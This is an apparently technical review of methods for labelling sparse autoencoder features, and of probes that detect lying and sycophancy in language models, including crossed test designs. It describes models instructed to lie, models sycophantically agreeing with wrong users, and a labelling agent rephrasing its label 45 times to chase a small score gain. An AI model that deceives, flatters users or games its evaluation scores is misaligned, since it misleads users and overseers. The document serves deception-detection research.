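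The researchers didn't hold the words fixed, which matters for interpreting the bottom row. An AUROC of 0.31 means the probe usually rated the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. The researchers suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned the tone of DolusChat, where lies are often reassuring and truthful answers are often disappointing. A denial such as "I don't know how to do that" is disappointing, so a probe that relied on tone would rate it as honest.

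*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of SAE features with ordinary probes, though it is not specifically about lying. It used 113 datasets from many sources, on subjects from grammar to the sports that athletes play. The texts in a dataset's two classes generally had different words. The researchers trained a probe on the features, usually 16 or 128, with the largest average difference between the classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the model's full state.

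They tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training data was scarce or unbalanced, or when some of the answers were wrong, and they often generalised worse to altered text, such as translations.

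An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how this could happen. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but they then had more text to work with than the ordinary probes. When the ordinary probes could also read all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

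Someone who needs only a lie detector currently has little reason to build it from SAE features. The main advantage of features is that each comes with a description, and that advantage disappears if the descriptions are wrong.

### Features that change with the instruction

Researchers can look for features that behave differently when a model lies, instead of searching labels. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer True or False. They used one prompt to tell the model that it was honest and must assess the statement correctly, a second to tell it that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly, and a neutral prompt with neither instruction.

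The researchers recorded the SAE features at the last token before the answer. For each feature $i$, they calculated the change in its average activation between the deceptive and truthful prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar f_{i,\text{deceptive}} - \bar f_{i,\text{truthful}}\right|$$

They regard the features that changed most as sensitive to deception. Overall, the deceptive prompt shifted the SAE features substantially, mostly in the early and middle layers, while the truthful and neutral prompts gave similar results.

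This method doesn't use the labels, so it could find a feature even if its label is "full stops". The statements are also identical in the two conditions, a better control than any of the lie detectors had. If half the statements are true, their truth cancels out in both averages, and so does the model's choice of True or False if it follows the instructions.

But only one of the instructions contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and attention can carry information about those words to the last token. A feature with a large $\Delta_i$ might respond to the words, to being told to lie, or to an intention to lie. The neutral prompt doesn't separate these possibilities, because it also lacks those words.

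A crossed set of instructions would help:

| | "truthful" | "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| "You must always be ..." | honest | lying |
| "You must never be ..." | lying | honest |

Each word now appears in one instruction to be honest and one to lie. A feature for the word "deceptive" would be active in the right-hand column, while a feature for being told to lie would be active in the two cells marked "lying".

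Another test could use the cases where a model fails to lie when instructed to. Llama 3.1 8B followed the deceptive instruction well on affirmative statements, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 10%. Gemma 2 9B followed it much less well on negated statements, where its accuracy fell only from 95% to 44%. In that 44% of cases, Gemma received the same instruction but answered correctly. A feature that is equally active whether Gemma's answer is correct or false tracks the instruction, or an attempt to follow it, rather than the falsehood of the answer.

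### A truth direction from one template

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, also selected features by behaviour, but combined them into a single direction. They wanted to detect sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. They first gave the model neutral prompts from a fixed template, which stated that a given answer to a question was correct and asked whether this was factually true. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a plausible wrong one. They then trained a classifier on the SAE features at the last token of the prompt, with a penalty that favours using few features. The classifier's weights define a truth direction.

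Next, a user confidently gave the wrong answer, and the model had to explain its reasoning and decide whether the user was correct. The researchers averaged the SAE features over the model's whole response and measured how far this average lay along the truth direction. They called the result $F(x)$. The corresponding score for the neutral prompt with the right answer was $T(x)$. After putting both scores on the same scale, they defined the hypocrisy gap as

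$$H(x) = T(x) - F(x)$$

A large gap means that the model's state pointed towards truth when the model was asked neutrally, but less so when it was explaining itself to the user.

The first stage changed only the answer, so the words were nearly fixed. However, the template had no negated version, so the direction might represent how closely the question and answer are associated instead of truth. The paper warns that the direction may depend on the template.

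In the second stage, the words weren't fixed. Every response ended with a line containing either "USER_IS_CORRECT" or "USER_IS_INCORRECT", and the average in $F(x)$ included that line. The score was supposed to predict this verdict, so it was partly computed from the answer. Leaving out the last line would be an easy improvement.

Even so, the score detected sycophancy with only modest accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.73 in Gemma, 0.59 in Llama and 0.55 in Qwen, and the interval for Qwen included 0.5, the value for guessing. Shiromani and colleagues compared the score with a baseline that used the model's probabilities for the two verdicts, but that baseline did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.50, so beating it is weak evidence of accuracy.

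### Counting the features that token labels hide

None of these studies measured how often a feature for truth or intent has a label that describes only tokens. Searching labels can't measure this because the search misses those features. The studies that selected features by behaviour could have measured it, but only after ruling out the effects of wording.

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to a suitable method. For each of their datasets, they found the single feature that best separated the two classes and had GPT-4o write a label for it. They published a selection of these labels. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it.

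Their results also show that a token label can be right even when a feature seems to track something more abstract. One feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, with an AUROC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had recorded activations at the last token of each text, and they found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature separated the two groups because of this difference in the dataset, so it would have been a mistake to relabel it "AI-written text".

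One could estimate how often token labels hide features for truth or intent by first finding features that pass crossed sets about truth or lying, without looking at their labels. An explainer would then label these features in the usual way, and someone would count the labels that mentioned only tokens. If 10 of 30 features got such labels, the estimated range for the true share would be about 17% to 53%. That range is wide, but it would give a labeller some idea of how much a search by label misses. The result would apply only to the particular model, SAE and labelling procedure, and it would not cover any truth or intent that the model spreads over many features.

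## Writing labels that can name sentence-level content

When a token label leaves something out, the remedy that takes the fewest resources is to give the explainer better evidence about the same feature. Letting a model run its own tests takes more. Other methods derive the label from the feature's direction instead of from excerpts, or replace the dictionary with one trained on longer stretches of text.

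### Better evidence for the same feature

A pipeline has already recorded where each feature is active, so it can count how often a feature is active on the token its label names with almost no extra work. "Full stops (5% of them)" is still a token label, but the percentage makes it obvious that a condition is missing. A label like "the word 'wait' (97%)" leaves little to explain.

To find the condition, the explainer needs passages long enough to contain it, and it also needs matched negatives. Suppose a property has nothing to do with the feature and holds for a share $b$ of sentences. The chance that it happens to fit all $n$ active excerpts and none of $m$ inactive ones is

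$$b^n (1-b)^m$$

For the property "ends in a full stop", $b$ is 1. Without negatives, this description always fits, but a single matched negative rules it out. A property that half of all sentences have will fit ten active excerpts by chance 1 time in 1,024, but will fit ten active excerpts and ten negatives only about one time in a million. An explainer can choose from hundreds of possible patterns, so with active excerpts alone, one of them may fit by chance.

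The formula only accounts for coincidences. Separating properties that usually occur together, as with the warnings about bridges in news reports, requires a crossed set, which includes examples of each property without the others.

The label should state the token and the condition separately, as in "full stop, after a false statement". Recorded activations are enough to check the token, but checking the condition requires crossed sets. If the condition later turns out to be improbable text rather than falsehood, only the second half of the label has to change. A search for "false" would also find this label. If nobody has worked out the condition, "full stop, condition unknown" is more accurate than "full stops".

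The halves can have separate scores as well, with fuzzing for the token and detection on matched negatives for the condition. If there has to be one number, the score that Wang and colleagues use is safer than accuracy. It combines the share of active passages that the scorer accepts, $r^+$, with the share of inactive passages that it rejects, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

If every negative contains a full stop, the label "full stops" has $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$. Its accuracy would be 0.50, but $I$ would be 0. This doesn't help with rare words, because with random negatives the label "the word 'bridge'" would still score close to 1.

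### Letting an agent run the tests

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that can check the labels it writes, unlike an explainer that writes each label in one step. They began by reading Delphi's labels for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of these didn't capture the right range of text, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the model's next token, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong.

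Their agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, could look at strong and weak activations, see which tokens a feature makes more likely, steer the model, and score its own draft labels. The most useful tool ran new sentences through the model. The agent could use it to test sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, pairs that differed only in the suspected element, and sentences meant to disprove its current hypothesis.

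Token labels need the kinds of correction the agent made for two features. For one, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. It wasn't, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. For the other, Delphi's label named the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

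The average scores show no such improvement. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features, including labels written by interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model through Neuronpedia.

| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
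| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best label | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Their summary compares 58% for the experts with averages of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score. The experts' average is 67.6%, still well below the other two.

For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the longer labels are more accurate because they account for weak activations, which make up over 98% of the total, and that the qualifications cause scoring errors. They also see weak evidence of a ceiling, since many features may have no clean one-sentence description. Both explanations are plausible, but the experts wrote their labels to satisfy the researchers' own criteria, so the claim that these labels are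 better needs an independent test. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the scoring, which may have favoured the labels it had written.

The agent's behaviour suggests that its target matters more than its tools. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain. It rarely used steering, which didn't raise its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and Delphi. An agent looking for sentence-level content should instead be scored on how well it predicts activations on crossed sets it hasn't seen.

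Parkhamchuk and Payne also sorted features by the share of their activation that falls on one token, and concluded that any method explains the most concentrated ones well. The falsehood feature is as concentrated as a feature can be, so a pipeline that relied on this conclusion would send it to the cheapest explainer. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which is far too much for a million features, but running it on 200 suspicious ones would cost between $78 and $340.

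### Reading the direction instead of the excerpts

A feature's direction is the same whichever token it is active on, so a method that reads the direction doesn't depend on the excerpts' length or marks. Meng and colleagues trained their labeller, SAEVerbalizer, to do this. They give a language model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and at one layer they add the feature's direction to the states at some of the prompt's tokens:

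$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_i}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\bar n$ is the average length of the state vectors at those tokens, and $\alpha$ is the strength, usually 0.2. The later layers process the altered states, and the model writes a label. Training changes only the parts of the model after the injection, so the directions keep their original meaning at the injection layer.

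An untrained Gemma 3 27B agreed with the existing labels for at most 2.5% of features. The table shows how agreement grew with training for directions from layer 16. The third test set contains features with low index numbers, which this kind of SAE is trained to make more general.

| Training labels | Ordinary test set | Stricter test set | Stricter, low index numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
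| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Agreement was much lower for directions from late layers. With 12,000 training labels, it fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53 on the ordinary test set. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because the model has less computation left after a late injection, although each layer also has a different SAE.

In some of their published examples, the new label is closer to the token than the old one. "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" became "forever", which may well be an improvement, since the strongest token in that feature's excerpts was always "forever". The falsehood feature's label would have to change the other way, from the token ("full stops") to the condition ("after false statements"). Training a verbalizer on token labels does little to encourage that change, and the verbalizer may repeat those labels'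 omissions even though it is never given an excerpt. Adding some verified sentence-level labels to the training set and testing it on others would show whether it can learn to name conditions.

Reversing a feature's direction and labelling the result wouldn't be a reliable check on whether the feature tracks falsehood. One might expect a falsehood feature to produce the label "true statements" when reversed, but when Meng and colleagues reversed a feature labelled "lessons learned", they got "lesson plan".

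Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe the model's whole state at a token rather than one feature. They turn the state into text that should be enough to rebuild it, so they don't need existing labels. To help label a feature, someone can run them at its active tokens and have an explainer summarise the descriptions. For the falsehood feature, the descriptions at active full stops might mention errors more often than those at inactive ones. They would also mention everything else in the state, so the comparison needs matched negatives as much as ordinary excerpts do. The small forum replication with scores close to chance also tested this method and found no advantage, but that is weak evidence either way.

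### Describing the effect on the output

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are easier to understand from what the model is about to write, and they cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) on the same class. For one such feature, a human expert wrote that it predicts a next token related to applications, while Delphi described patterns in the input. The expert's label scored 55% on detection and Delphi's scored 85.5%, though the researchers consider the expert's label correct. Detection measures how well a label identifies the text that activates a feature, so an accurate description of the feature's effect can still score badly.

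The label should therefore list the effect separately from the token and the condition. If the falsehood feature made "Actually" and "However" more likely after a full stop, that would suggest that the sentence's content matters. It wouldn't show that the feature responds to falsehood, because writers also use these words to qualify true statements. Not every feature will provide such a clue. Liu and Deng found a coherent group of promoted tokens for only about a quarter of features in their main Gemma 2 results.

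### Rewarding features that persist

The remaining methods train a new SAE, so the old features and their labels no longer apply. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the idea that a passage's meaning changes more slowly than its words. It assigns 20% of the features to a high-level group and trains their activations $\mathbf{z}_t$ to be similar at neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ token pairs, one half of the extra loss is

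$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than those from other pairs in the batch. Without that comparison, features could satisfy the loss by staying constant everywhere.

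The temporal SAE's features predicted an exam question's subject, such as European history, and which question a token came from better than ordinary SAE features did. When the researchers replaced the comparison with a plain penalty for change, accuracy on these two tasks fell by 7 and 10 percentage points in Pythia-160M. Yet for Gemma 2 2B, the average label score was 0.83 for the temporal SAE and both ordinary SAEs, so the score did not reflect the change in features.

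Subjects persist from word to word, but falsehood may not. In "Paris is the capital of Italy. Rome is older.", the first claim becomes false only near its end, and the next sentence is a new claim. A falsehood feature that was active on one full stop but not on the tokens around it would increase the extra loss if it were in the high-level group, so training would probably leave it among the other 80%. Someone who searched only the high-level group would then miss it.

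*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets each feature learn how long to persist. Feature $j$ has an ordinary activation $a_j^{(t)}$ and a running state

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The slowest features predicted a text's current subject almost as well as features chosen using subject labels. However, the running state creates a new problem for labellers because it carries over between sentences. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, 43% of the state remains after eight tokens. If an eight-token true statement immediately follows a false one, the falsehood feature's state would still be raised at the second full stop. A test of individual claims should therefore record $a_j^{(t)}$ or run each sentence separately.

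### Averaging over a whole reply

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average state over a whole conversation turn. They changed only the input, keeping the same architecture and loss. They expect averaging to cancel out details that vary from token to token and preserve properties that many tokens share.

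One of their examples is closer to the imagined falsehood feature than the addition feature in code was. A model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE's active features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The researchers found no matching feature in the ordinary SAE.

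The example was chosen by hand, and the labels don't establish what the features respond to. The top excerpts shown for the first feature are wrong answers to very similar puzzles. If chat models usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature that responds to the puzzles themselves would have the same top excerpts. A crossed set could separate the two explanations by including correct answers to such puzzles, such as "The highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is indeed 88."

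| Digit to avoid | Number given | "is indeed" | "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 88 | true | false |
| 9 | 99 | false | true |
| 8 | 99 | true | false |
| 8 | 88 | false | true |

No single word or pair of words here predicts whether a sentence is true. A feature for the puzzles should be active on all eight sentences, and a feature for wrong answers should be active only on the four that contain them.

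Der and colleagues also measured how well the features describe a reply overall. Claude summarised each reply under 24 headings, and a judge then compared lists of feature labels with the summary. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. In a second test, the judge used only the labels to pick the right text out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the ordinary features that had the highest peaks. Averaging gave a fuller general description but lost details that distinguish one text from another. One of the 24 headings was factuality, so separate results for each heading would have been more informative here.

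Single claims might get lost when activations are averaged over a turn, as a rough calculation shows. Training turns averaged about 168 tokens, so if a falsehood changes the state at one full stop, the average contains only 1/168 of that change. Unrelated variation shrinks by only about 13, the square root of 168, if it is independent from token to token. The falsehood would be about 13 times harder to detect in the average than at the full stop. A topic present at every token would be about 13 times easier to detect in the average than at any one token. The puzzle answer was a single short sentence, so it avoided most of this problem.

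Averaging also makes it hard to find the false claim in a longer reply. Removing one sentence at a time and seeing when the feature becomes inactive would be better than running the turn-averaged SAE on each token. The SAE's reconstruction error on individual tokens is 1.8 times the size of the signal, which is worse than reconstructing every state as zero.

A nested version partly avoids this problem. Half of its features learn to reconstruct the average, while the full dictionary reconstructs individual tokens. It also had features for wrong answers in the puzzle example, and its token-level error was only slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162). But its feature lists came last in the comparisons with the summaries.

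### Three ways to train on passages

Wang and colleagues divided documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the states within each passage. They then compared three training targets. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ be the averages for two neighbouring passages, which the model processed separately, and let $\widehat{\mathbf{y}}$ be the SAE's output. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the passage it receives:

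$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|\widehat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - s\boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|_2^2$$

Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour instead, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\widehat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - s\boldsymbol{\mu}_B\|_2^2 + \|\widehat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B) - s\boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|_2^2\Big)$$

Joint-Chunk does both. In the main experiments, it gives 80% of the weight to its own passage and 20% to the neighbour, and uses only half of the dictionary to predict the neighbour. All three also have a small term that revives inactive features.

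Cross-Chunk's training encourages it to drop wording that doesn't carry over to the next passage. It was the best at finding a passage from the same document among 749 candidates when the two passages shared few words. The right passage was in its top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for the temporal SAE. But neighbouring passages tend to share a topic, whereas a true statement can easily follow a false one. If false statements cluster in certain documents, as in the toy data of Ravfogel and colleagues, Cross-Chunk might learn how reliable a document is, but that wouldn't identify which of its claims are false.

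In the census of 1,000 random features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features counted as high-level, about twice the 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. The temporal SAE reached 16.8%, so encouraging persistence didn't help in this test. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, didn't know which SAE a feature came from. It counted a feature as high-level only if at least six of ten excerpts shared a concept that no rule about form could explain.

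With samples of this size, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But a specific subject, such as volcanoes, is enough to pass, so the result doesn't show that twice as many features respond to claims.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

The reasoning test came closer to separating content from words. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote passages that each showed one of five reasoning patterns, including planning and backtracking. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues chose one feature per pattern and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They tested the features on 100 new passages per pattern and on two rewrites of each passage. The cue-free rewrite kept the reasoning but removed words such as "wait". The cue-only rewrite kept the topic and some of the cue words but removed the reasoning.

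Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the cue-free passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The cutoff allowed a 5% rate on ordinary documents, so the token-level features did no better than they would on unrelated text.

Cue-free passages alone couldn't show that Mean-Chunk's feature tracks backtracking, because a feature for stories about journeys might also be active on them if many of the stories involve a change of route. The cue-only passages keep the same setting, so a journey feature should be active on them too. They therefore check for topic as well as for words, unlike George Ma and colleagues' method of inserting cues into unrelated text.

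The comparison between SAEs favors Mean-Chunk. The cue-free passages left out the words that had activated the two token-level SAEs, and the cue-only passages kept them. No passages were built this way around the words that contributed most to Mean-Chunk's features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying they want to find reasoning that lacks the usual cues. The test suits that purpose, but it exaggerates the general difference between the SAEs.

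The combined score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected, over all five patterns. It also needs careful interpretation, because a detector that is never active would get 50% by rejecting everything. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, both below that. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better but not impressive.

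The scoring method also affected the results. When the researchers scored the ordinary SAE over 128-token passages and reset its cutoff, its backtracking feature's detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection rate on the cue-only passages rose by 24 points.

### The test these methods still need

None of the main evaluations of these methods keeps a sentence's words fixed and changes its claim. The temporal and persistent SAEs had to recover subjects, the turn-averaged SAE had to match summaries, and the chunk-level SAEs had to find related passages, scientific fields and patterns of reasoning. Even the cue-only rewrites were new paragraphs that shared a topic and a few words with the originals. The agent's paired sentences could provide the missing test, but only if someone directs the agent to change the claim. **A feature can respond to meaning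 in all of these tests without responding to whether anything is true.**

An advantage of passage-level SAEs is that, in the ferry example, a 128-token passage would contain both the final claim and the earlier sentence that makes it false. One could end the passage with "The last boat back is indeed at eight." and then vary "six" or "eight" in each sentence and "indeed" or "not" in the last one. This gives eight passages, four of which contradict themselves, and no single word predicts which. A chunk-level feature active on exactly those four would be much better evidence for a label about contradiction than any result so far.

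Until someone runs such a test, the ordinary SAE with better evidence is the more sensible choice for labels about single claims, because it keeps the position of the activation, which averaging discards. Chunk-level and turn-averaged features are more promising for properties of a whole reply, such as its topic, style or a change of plan.

### A template for the label

A full label has room for everything that a short one leaves out. The entries below are invented.

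| Part | Falsehood feature | "Wait" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Token | full stop | the word "wait" |
| Condition | the sentence it ends is false | none found |
| Share of the token's occurrences | 5% | 97% |
| Exceptions | false statements about chemistry | "wait" inside a name |
| Effect on the output | moves the model's judgement towards FALSE | not tested |
| Evidence for the condition | 17 of 20 crossed sets, four topics | no difference between claims in 20 sets |

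The short forms would be "full stop, after a false statement (not chemistry)" and "the word 'wait'". Anyone who publishes labels like these should also report:

- the model, layer, SAE and feature number;
- the length of the excerpts, the range of activation strengths, and whether the explainer saw matched negatives;
- which models wrote and scored the label, and whether they were the same;
- each score together with its negatives and the share of them that contain the named token;
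- the crossed sets that failed as well as those that passed, with activations compared to the feature's usual strength;
- any edits to the feature, including those that had no effect.
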